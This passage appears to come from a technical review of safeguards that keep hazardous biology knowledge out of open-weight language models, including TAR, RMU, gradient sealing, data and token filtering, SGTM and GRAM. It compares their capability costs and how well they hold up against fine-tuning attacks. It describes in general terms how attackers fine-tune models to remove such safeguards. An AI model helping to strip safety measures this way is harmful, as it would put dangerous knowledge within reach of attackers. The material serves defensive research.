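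General loss is the drop in the general score, which is the average on MMLU without the subjects related to the hazardous domain. RMU's general loss was 1.5 points or less in each domain, while TAR's was 12.6 points in biology, 11.7 in chemistry and 7.5 in cybersecurity. Random guessing would score about 25 points, so TAR's biology version lost about 30 percent of the general knowledge that the test can detect. Tamirisa and colleagues described the loss in their first version as "a modest trade-off", which seems to understate it, since the safeguard covers only one part of biology.

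The score leaves out related subjects, so it doesn't measure spillover. For RMU, Zephyr-7B's scores on virology and college biology provide some evidence of it. For TAR, one can only say that the spillover adds to an already large general loss.

Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR that protects refusals instead of removing knowledge. It lowered the success rate of harmful prompts after fine-tuning from 72.5 to 63.9 percent, and the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. They pointed out that 6.3 was still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models, and left a full study of the effect on capabilities to later work.

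### What later tests of TAR found

The first version of the TAR paper, from 2024, reported that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It tested attacks of up to 5,000 steps, although two of its 28 attacks succeeded. The 2025 version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. The average biology score after attacks rose between the two versions, from 31.3 to 35.2 percent for TAR and from 57.7 to 64.9 percent for RMU.

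The same thing has happened across the field. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have not confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps for any defence. Developers have to choose which attacks to try, and a defence may fail against one they didn't think of.

Outside testers have since found that TAR's general loss is also larger than the original scores suggest. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured safety and capability every 100 steps during 500-step attacks on 11 open-weight models. Safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and add up the products over the whole attack:

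TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

The tamper resistance integral (TRI) runs from 0 to 1. Because it multiplies a model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its accuracy on the general tests, a model cannot score well by losing its general abilities. A model that guessed at every WMDP-Bio question and kept 65 percent accuracy on the general tests throughout an attack would score about 0.49. The best of the 11 models, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, scored 0.358 without any special defence.

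TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144, which Dahlgren and Muhamed describe as a "severe capability collapse". This implies that the model answered about 8 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions and 14 percent of the general ones correctly. A model that had only lost its knowledge would guess and get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so TAR's model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The loss is clearly general, because none of the five MMLU subjects in the test was biological (they included astronomy, philosophy and world history).

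Circuit breaking scored 0.297, slightly below the 0.316 of an undefended Llama model of the same size. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to teach it to behave safely despite the disturbance, scored 0.321. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so these differences are too small to rank the methods, but there is no sign that either method adds much durability.

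*TamperTest* averages scores over an attack, so they don't show how much of TAR's damage was present at release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the published TAR model before any attack, on a sample of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model answered about 18 percent correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 18 percent isn't far above guessing.

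A user who tried such a model would notice the problem within minutes. Its failure to follow a requested format matters as much as its lost knowledge, because it affects summaries and computer code as well as exam questions. The drop in MT-Bench scores was an early sign of this, although the model seemed weaker but still usable judging by its MMLU accuracy of 54.7 percent.

### Other defences in TamperBench

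Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* because developers had tested their defences with different attacks and measures, so the results could not be compared. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine types of attack, and for each pairing of model and attack it tries 40 configurations to find the most damaging. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90 percent of its pre-attack MMLU-Pro score, since a fully compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answers harmful requests.

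Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Some of that reduction may come from the general damage, because a model that has lost most of its abilities will write less specific and less convincing answers to harmful requests.

The researchers then applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters each, using the inventors' own settings. The results do not form a neat trade-off:

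- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09. Their average harm scores under malicious attacks still reached 0.70 or more.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models.
- TAR reduced average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

CTRL and T-Vaccine are the worst case for a developer because they ruin the model and provide little durability. CRL, which extends circuit breaking, is more appealing. A version published by its inventors kept the undefended model's MMLU-Pro score and lowered average harm after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did not change average harm under malicious attacks. It may be worth having for a developer who worries that customers will remove a safeguard by accident.

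In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested defences that protect refusals. They left for future work the defences that rely on a model lacking dangerous knowledge, so their harm scores cannot show whether a model relearns virology. The MMLU-Pro scores are more widely informative because they measure damage to general capability, which would affect any user.

### Gradient sealing

TAR changes the model broadly to hinder future learning. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to block learning in a small part of the model. They aim to prevent a model from acquiring a forbidden capability, even one it never had.

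Fine-tuning relies on gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. To reach a weight, the learning signal has to pass through the model's gates, simple functions that control how strongly each internal channel responds. The signal through one gate is proportional to

c × φ′(u) × h

where u is the input to the gate, φ′(u) is the slope of the gate's function at that input, h is the activation entering that part of the model, and c collects the effects of everything else. When u is strongly negative, the slope is almost zero and hardly any signal gets through.

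The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and records which gates' inputs rise. It then discards the copy and trains the original model to push those gates' inputs below a negative threshold on forbidden text, suppress forbidden answers, and keep its normal performance on retain text. The single short fine-tuning run on the copy replaces the hundreds of simulated attacks used in TAR.

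To compare defences fairly, Li, Wang and colleagues adjusted every model in their main comparisons until it kept at least 95 percent of the original's general performance. Zephyr-7B scores about 58 on MMLU, so it could lose up to 3 points. They then fine-tuned each model on hazardous text that the defender had not seen. After 125 steps, the undefended model scored 65.4 percent on WMDP-Bio, the gradient-sealed one 34.1 percent and the RMU one 34.8 percent. In cybersecurity, the gradient-sealed model scored 30.2 percent, somewhat better than the RMU model's 32.5 percent because a lower score means less hazardous knowledge.

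Gradient sealing therefore kept most of the knowledge out with a small loss of general capability, but so did RMU, which did slightly better on the other two biology measures. RMU failed badly against the attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, so an attack that it withstands is probably too weak to show whether a new method is durable. Li, Wang and colleagues also did not include TAR in the comparison.

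In their other experiments, the researchers asked about invented authors to be sure the models had never learned the answers. They measured how much of each answer, counting back from its end, a model predicted correctly. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, gradient sealing reduced the highest score an attacker could reach from 50.1 to 27.9 percent, counting only attacked models that kept at least 90 percent of their general performance. On Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from Alibaba, the score was 98.4 percent with the safeguard and 98.5 without it. The defence worked better on Qwen when the defender could train on exactly the facts the attacker would use, which a real developer will seldom know. In that case, after five passes through the data, the defended model reached 45.1 percent and the undefended one 90.9.

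On a smaller Qwen model, the researchers also measured the gates' average slope on forbidden text. It fell from 0.400 to 0.308 when they applied the safeguard, then rose to 0.374 after ten passes of fine-tuning, which means the gates had mostly reopened. All the results come from single training runs, so small differences between methods are hard to trust.

### The cost to legitimate fine-tuning

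Benchmark scores at release do not measure how well a model learns from further training. A safeguard that works by making a model hard to train further could leave every score unchanged and still make the model useless to organisations that want to fine-tune it.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether models safeguarded with TAR could still learn economics. They fine-tuned the biology version for 800 steps on economics texts, and its accuracy on MMLU's two high-school economics subjects rose from 56.7 to 64.2 percent. Its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 24.0, so the model improved at economics without losing the safeguard. The cybersecurity version's economics accuracy rose from 56.8 to 62.2 percent.

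These gains are encouraging but hard to interpret, because TAR had already damaged the model's general knowledge. Fine-tuning may have repaired some of that damage instead of teaching the model anything new. Testing this would require fine-tuning an undefended model on the same texts and comparing the two models' gains.

Li, Wang and colleagues made that comparison for gradient sealing, also with economics:

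| Model | Sealed: before | Sealed: after | Gap to undefended model: before | Gap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9% | 63.6% | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

Both sealed models nearly caught up with their undefended counterparts. On a third model, Qwen3.5-2B, economics training lowered accuracy slightly with or without the safeguard. The safeguard kept a small advantage when the researchers attacked that model after its economics training. Gradient sealing therefore seems to barely reduce a user's ability to fine-tune, at least for a distant subject.

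Economics is an easy test, however, because it is far from what the safeguard blocks. A vaccine laboratory would want to train the model on virology and cell biology, which are much closer. To simulate attacks in biology for TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues used text that a language model had labelled as cellular biology and a general collection of biology questions and answers. This trained the model to resist learning from ordinary biology, so if the method worked as intended, a laboratory that fine-tuned the model on cell-biology papers would meet the same resistance as someone trying to build a weapon.

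This is a spillover loss that appears only when somebody tries to train the model. Neither the TAR paper nor the gradient-sealing paper reports a test of it. A suitable experiment would fine-tune defended and undefended models on benign virology, then compare their accuracy on benign virology questions.

### Durability and general loss

RMU and circuit breaking reduce general capability only slightly but are not very durable, while TAR is more durable and reduces general capability more. This pattern suggests that making safeguards more durable requires giving up some general capability, and Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments on the parts of TAR partly support that. The table shows the biology scores from the 2024 version of their paper. The weight is how much training emphasizes resisting attacks relative to preserving performance on retain text.

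| Version of the safeguard | General score | Hazardous score | Hazardous score after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 59.4 |
| Initial safeguard and simulated attacks, weight 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 |
| Initial safeguard and simulated attacks, weight 4 | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |

Increasing the weight from 1 to 4 lowered the score after attacks by 9.5 points and general performance by 7.6 points, which is a steep trade-off. But the version with weight 1 was much more durable than the initial safeguard alone. It also had a higher general score, probably because the later training also rewards good performance on retain text. Much of TAR's general loss may come from a crude initial safeguard, since RMU removed about as much hazardous knowledge from the same model while lowering general performance by 1.5 points.

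Hossain and colleagues found further signs that defences reduce capability more than they need to. They searched for better settings for Booster and for a variant of TAR, using a weakened attack. The new settings reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases. On one Llama model, for example, the drop in MMLU-Pro score caused by the TAR variant shrank from 13 points to 7. Some defences also became more effective against the weak attack, and on one model Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength attacks, every version still ended with a harm score of at least 0.82.

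## Experiments on safeguards built in during pretraining

RMU and TAR both start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead keep that material out of the training data, or steer what the model learns from it into a small set of weights and delete those weights before release.

Experiments with both approaches have found much smaller losses of general capability than TAR causes, and fine-tuning takes longer to undo these safeguards than to undo RMU. The spillover is less certain, mainly because researchers have set different boundaries for the removed field.

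### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove dual-use biology. Each model processed 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, were half web pages and half a mix of academic text and instruction-following examples. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total.

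The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained to recognise hazardous biology, reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The program discards those above a chosen threshold.

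The "strong" filter skips the second-stage classifier and discards every document the keyword list flags, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter is the same during pretraining but uses the classifier during annealing, where it discarded 4.96 percent of the documents.

Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model. In Leike's terms, the development tax is small, although the researchers saved work by using papers that Li and colleagues had already sorted into hazardous and ordinary biology.

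O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the WMDP-Bio test before using it to measure the intended loss. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options. They also made a version in which the model sees and rates each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

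| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU, all subjects | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The intended loss was complete when the answer options were hidden, with the filtered models doing about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, the filtered models kept 50 to 60 percent of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that may be because a model can rule out implausible answers without knowing the right one.

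Filtering reduced general capability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. By comparison, TAR's biology version lost 12.6 points on unrelated MMLU subjects. The filters' measured effects may be partly noise, because the unfiltered model itself scored 44.9 on MMLU in this comparison and 45.7 in another in the same paper.

The strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU could also be a narrow loss. If every subject counts equally and the four that overlap with biology account for the whole drop, those four fell by an average of about 24 points, which would bring a model of this ability down to roughly chance accuracy. Since O'Brien and colleagues saw no degradation outside biology, the drop is either noise or a loss in biology.

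### How filter precision affects spillover

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are hazardous. Low recall leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. When precision is low, much of the discarded text is benign, and losing it causes spillover if it comes from neighbouring fields.

The keyword list has a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as evidence of how much benign text a filter can catch, but attributes them to a classifier. In O'Brien and colleagues' paper, the figures are for the keyword list alone, so they are directly relevant to the strong filter, which uses only that list.

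Precision is probably even lower on ordinary web pages. To train their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues used a large language model to label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. By the counts in their paper, the model labeled about 11 percent of them hazardous. If that sample is typical, the strong filter discards roughly eight benign documents for every hazardous one. In total, the filter discarded about 35 million pretraining documents.

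The filter discards documents on some subjects more than others. A published selection of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "in situ hybridisation" (a routine laboratory technique) and "elvitegravir" (an HIV drug). An article explaining that an inactivated vaccine leaves the body with memory B cells contains two of the terms, so the filter discards it. If text were discarded at random, the model could usually learn the same facts from another page, but other pages on how vaccines work are likely to contain the same terms and be discarded too.

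There should therefore be spillover in immunology, virology and the study of infectious disease, and very little in botany. O'Brien and colleagues' measure of benign biology is not well suited to detecting this spillover, because it covers only school and college biology and leaves out virology and medical genetics.

Leaving out virology is reasonable to a point, since a lower virology score is partly evidence that the filter worked. But it also means that no loss in virology can count as a cost of the filter, even a large loss on harmless questions. Losses in medical genetics aren't counted either, though the subject matters to people who diagnose inherited diseases and have no interest in pathogens.

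A fairer test would go through the questions in these two subjects one by one and keep only those that no biosecurity expert would want a model to fail. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so anyone could run this test.

Their results also hint that filter precision matters. The strong and weak filters treat the pretraining data identically and differ only in whether a classifier keeps some of the flagged annealing documents. With the classifier, the MMLU score was 1.6 points higher, while the hazardous score was 1.4 points lower with the options shown and 2.3 points higher with them hidden. The classifier therefore preserved some general knowledge with little or no change in the intended loss of hazardous knowledge. This compares just two training runs, so it needs repeating.

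Even the classifier had a threshold of only 0.0105, so it discarded documents that it rated as having slightly more than a 1 percent chance of being hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5, the full filter would have removed 0.94 percent of pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter, and they regard better classification as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

### How long filtering lasts

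O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning their models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the researchers do not claim that continuing would be expensive.

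Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, meant to simulate a company adapting a model to its own documents, did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. The same training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The filtering result suggests that honest customers will not undo this safeguard by accident through ordinary fine-tuning.

Filtering and TAR also resist removal for different reasons. TAR trains a model to be bad at learning a subject, which may hinder a laboratory that fine-tunes it on ordinary cell biology. A filtered model was trained on little text about the subject, but it presumably learns about as fast as any other model would from the same starting point. A vaccine laboratory would still have to supply the papers and the training time.

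The researchers also added false information during annealing, using a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with mistakes. They hoped this would make the model harder to retrain than one that lacked the information. The false information slowed relearning slightly on one test but often raised the model's score on hazardous knowledge, perhaps because text that only sounds like biology still helps a model guess answers. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

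### Filtering individual tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested whether filtering training data by token instead of by document reduces the damage to a model's abilities in neighbouring subjects. If a page about growing lettuce mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, whereas a token filter can drop only that sentence.

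Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous capabilities to appear, so they chose to remove medicine and protect the neighbouring field of biology. Their definition of medicine covers diagnosis and treatment, human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. It includes the two subjects that O'Brien and colleagues left out of their measure of benign biology, so a drop in performance on either counts as an intended loss.

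To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just its last word. Running this tool on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier.

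The classifier labeled at least one token as medical in about 77 percent of documents. A separate document-level classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the feature-based labels. Filtering whole documents would therefore have removed about one non-medical token for every medical one and left many scattered medical passages in place.

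Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In masking, the model reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model cannot read them.

#### Compute slowdown

The researchers needed a measure that works for models too weak to pass medical exams, so they used prediction error, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. (Researchers call this quantity "loss", which is unrelated to the kinds of capability loss discussed here.) They then expressed the error as an amount of training compute. The compute slowdown in a field is

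S = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the compute that went into the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute that an unfiltered model would need to predict text in that field equally well. A slowdown of 1 means that filtering had no effect on the field. A slowdown of 10 means that an unfiltered model could have done as well with a tenth of the compute. This resembles Leike's preferred way of stating a performance tax, except that he counted the compute for answering questions and this measure counts the compute for training.

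For the largest model, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold in medicine, while filtering documents caused one of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. To find C_unfiltered, the researchers drew a line through the results of unfiltered models of different sizes. They trained each model with an amount of compute suited to its size, which grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 appears to lie beyond that range, so it would depend on extending the line to models smaller than any they trained. The figure of 30 doesn't depend on extending the line, and there is little doubt that token filtering removed far more.

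#### What the filtered models lost

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on MMLU's biology questions and equally well on other sciences and the humanities. A developer would hope for this pattern, in which filtering removes nearly all of the targeted capability, slightly reduces a related one and causes no visible general loss.

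In another experiment, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. When the models were equally ignorant of medicine, the token-filtered ones predicted biology text better than the document-filtered ones. This result is more direct evidence that precision reduces spillover than the comparison between the strong and weak filters is, because it covers many settings and holds the intended loss constant. However, filters that removed more text lowered performance on everything, so a developer who tries to catch every hazardous phrase will eventually cause a general loss too.

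The researchers also turned their largest models into chatbots and asked them common health questions. Another language model graded the answers for correctness, and the token-filtered models scored between a tenth and a twentieth as high as the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). When asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, another answered that a cold involves a lack of heat.

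These answers show what an intended loss can look like to a user. The models produced fluent nonsense instead of saying that they didn't know, which could be dangerous for someone who is ill. Medicine is also one of the most useful subjects for a model to cover, so no developer would release a general-purpose model like this one. The experiment shows how precisely a filter can remove one field without damaging others, but it has little bearing on whether users would accept the result, because far more people want medical answers than want to know how to make a virus more transmissible.

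Token removal was also the most durable method in their fine-tuning tests. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one with RMU to match the unfiltered model. Masking required 3 times as much as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times. Document filtering's small advantage over RMU contrasts with O'Brien and colleagues' results, perhaps because medicine is scattered across so many documents that a document filter misses much of it.

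### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Both kinds of filter must find the hazardous text, and the model learns from any they miss. Shilov and colleagues try to limit the damage from such misses with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which trains the model on the hazardous text but controls where it stores what it learns.

Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the hazardous field, and a classifier sorts the training text into three groups. Training then treats each group differently:

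- On text that is clearly hazardous, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved ones.
- On text that is clearly benign, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On text that the classifier is unsure about, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Anyone who publishes the model this way publishes a copy without them.

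The method tolerates mistakes because of how it handles the uncertain group. If a hazardous document ends up there, training can change any weight, but most of the changes go to the reserved weights because they already contribute most to predicting such text. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the changes in small models. They also found that leakage of hazardous knowledge into the other weights decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

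The first SGTM experiment removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. It left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more of the language than filtering did. SGTM also left the model somewhat worse at English, which is a general capability loss.

#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

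In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with articles labelled by an ordinary topic classifier. They targeted all biology knowledge for removal and compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because biology appears in those too.

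The strict filter prevents the model from learning some biology that the weak filter lets through, but it also discards most of the data on three neighbouring fields, so the larger intended loss comes with spillover. SGTM did better than either filter. Among models that were equally good at general topics, the SGTM model was worst at biology, and the same was true among models that were equally good at the neighbouring fields.

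SGTM slowed the model's learning of general topics, a penalty that Shilov and colleagues put at 6 percent of training compute. That is trivial for a model this small, but a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would notice it. The company could presumably recover the lost performance by paying for extra compute, but it couldn't recover knowledge of three deleted sciences that way.

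The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never had a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Biology tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Undoing SGTM took about seven times as much text as undoing RMU, but no more than undoing the strict filter. The strict filter took only 8 percent more text to undo than the weak one, a small gain for removing medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM is about as durable as a filter, so the main reason to prefer it is that it does less damage to other capabilities.

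#### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several fields at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each hazardous field, and deleting a module removes the model's knowledge of that field. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and its virology module, but training updates the module more often. On ordinary text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model's general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

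Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio, which is closely related to the compute slowdown. They take a model trained on all the data and find the point in its training run when it predicted text in a given field as well as the tested model does. The compute ratio is the fraction of the run completed by that point. A ratio of 1 means the tested model has lost nothing in the field, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is as good as the model trained on all the data was halfway through its run.

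A compute ratio of 0.5 corresponds roughly to a slowdown of 2, and SGTM's 6 percent penalty to a ratio of about 0.94. The conversion is approximate because the compute ratio compares a model with earlier stages of a single training run, while the slowdown compares it with smaller models that have each finished training.

Their most realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist computer code. The models read 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of the four fields. The main findings, averaged over five combinations of modules, were:

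- Deleting a module removed its field almost as completely as never training on it.
- Performance on general text stayed close to that of the model trained on everything.
- In the fields that the developer chose to keep, GRAM did better than a filtered model.
- After fine-tuning on hazardous text, GRAM's deleted fields recovered only partly, while a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

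So the intended loss is close to that of filtering, and the general loss is close to zero. The spillover into subjects such as ordinary biology is unknown, because the published comparison covers only general text and the four fields themselves. The general text also includes web pages and code, so a drop in ordinary biology would be hard to see in its score.

When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM isolated the hazardous fields much better than filtering did, which agrees with the results for SGTM. They also tested a simpler alternative, training a model on filtered data and then adding the hazardous fields back with separate adapters. In most tests it did about as well as GRAM, but it did worse when labels were missing or several adapters were active together.

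One training run of a GRAM model with four modules can produce sixteen versions, which makes it cheaper for a company to offer vetted users a version with more modules on its own servers. The benefit is smaller for a laboratory that needs to run the model on its own computers, because if the developer sent the laboratory the virology module, anyone who obtained a copy could use it.

Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary. Anthropic collaborated on it but has not applied it to its production models. How to train a GRAM model to follow instructions is still an open question.

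### The four methods compared

The methods differ in too many ways for their numbers to be ranked directly, so the table lists each experiment's findings in the measures that experiment used.

| | Document filtering | Token removal | SGTM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 254 million | 5 billion |
| Field removed | Dual-use biology | Medicine | All biology | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, specialist code |
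| Intended loss | At chance with options hidden, about 35% with options shown | Near chance on medical exams; slowdown above 7,000 | Greater than filtering at equal general performance | Almost as great as filtering |
| Spillover loss | Virology and medical genetics left out of the test | Slight drop in biology | Less than filtering for equal removal | No separate score |
| General loss | Under 2 points on MMLU | None visible on other MMLU subjects | 6% more training compute | Close to zero |
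| Resistance to fine-tuning | 10,000 steps | 13 times as much text as RMU | 7 times as much text as RMU | Similar to filtering |

None of the methods reduced general capability nearly as much as TAR did, which weakens the case that durable safeguards must reduce it. TAR causes a large loss because it changes an already trained model in which hazardous and ordinary knowledge share the same weights. A model that never learned the hazardous knowledge, or learned it in separate weights, doesn't need such drastic changes.

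The experiments also suggest that much of the spillover comes from imprecise methods rather than the subject matter. Token filters spared more biology than document filters did, and SGTM spared more of the neighbouring sciences than a filter that discarded them entirely. Some spillover would remain even with perfect methods if Young is right that hazardous and benign questions sometimes depend on the same knowledge. The two experiments with the clearest results on spillover don't test this very well, because they removed medicine and biology as a whole. Separating medicine from botany is easier than separating the dual-use part of virology from the rest of it.

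### Small models and frontier models

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, the most capable that companies build. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 45 percent on MMLU and 43 percent on their repaired version of WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65 percent on the repaired WMDP-Bio. A model with little knowledge of virology can lose only a little, so a safeguard's intended loss and its spillover will both look smaller than they would in a stronger model.

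Increasing model size could also weaken the safeguards. A keyword list with a recall of 98 percent misses 2 percent of the hazardous documents. A small model learns little from them, but larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might acquire a dangerous capability from the few passages that a filter misses, even though filtering became more effective as their own models grew.

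Neither the slowdown nor the ratio measures whether a model has enough knowledge to help an attacker, which is what matters for security. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones fell further behind the full model in virology when the module was removed. But the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. Similarly, a slowdown of 30 leaves a model with 1.8 billion parameters with almost no medical knowledge, because a thirtieth of its training compute is too little to learn much. A thirtieth of a frontier model's compute could still be enough to train a competent model.

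Most of the experiments also tested base models, which have been through pretraining but have not learned to hold a conversation or use tools. Such tests can miss capability losses that appear in chatbots. Rathi and Radford trained chatbots to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal learned this well, refusing medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, a serious general loss that its earlier scores on science and the humanities had not shown.

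Multiple-choice questions are limited in a similar way, because they test whether a model can recognise a fact, while a scientist is more likely to want help planning an experiment or finding out why it failed. A model could therefore lose a few points on a biology exam and become much less useful in a laboratory. A model that scores at chance on WMDP-Bio might still help an attacker with parts of the work that need no virology, such as ordering equipment or interpreting data.

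### Hazardous text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can still use a hazardous paper when its abstract is in the prompt. They tested the models on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from such abstracts. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract.

A vaccine laboratory can therefore recover some of what filtering removed, but it will get less help with questions where nobody knows which paper to look for.

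An attacker can do the same. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, since someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. But a model may still explain a paper that its reader would not understand. They also found that adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped the models from answering even with the abstract in the prompt. This also prevents the vaccine laboratory from using the easiest workaround for the intended loss of capability. It doesn't reliably stop an attacker, because none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful prompt.

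## Tests that find losses general benchmarks miss

Developers usually check a safeguard for side effects with MMLU, which averages scores across 57 subjects. Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's virology score from 70 percent to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. If every subject counts equally, the average falls by 45/57, or 0.79 points. If virology, medical genetics, high school biology and college biology each fall by 45 points, the average falls by 3.2 points.

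Some evaluation programs count every question equally instead, which hides losses in small subjects even more. The smallest subjects each have 100 of the roughly 14,000 test questions, so a model that loses its ability in one of them scores about 0.3 points lower.

Drops this small are hard to tell from noise. A model that answers 60 percent of 14,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of questions alone, and retraining the model would add more variation. The two MMLU scores that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their unfiltered model differ by 0.8 points, about as much as the score would fall if the model lost a whole subject. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that filtering caused no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose. It gave a margin of 0.4 points either way for scores on a test of harmful capabilities. With a similar margin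 on MMLU, the collapse of one subject could easily pass as no significant drop.

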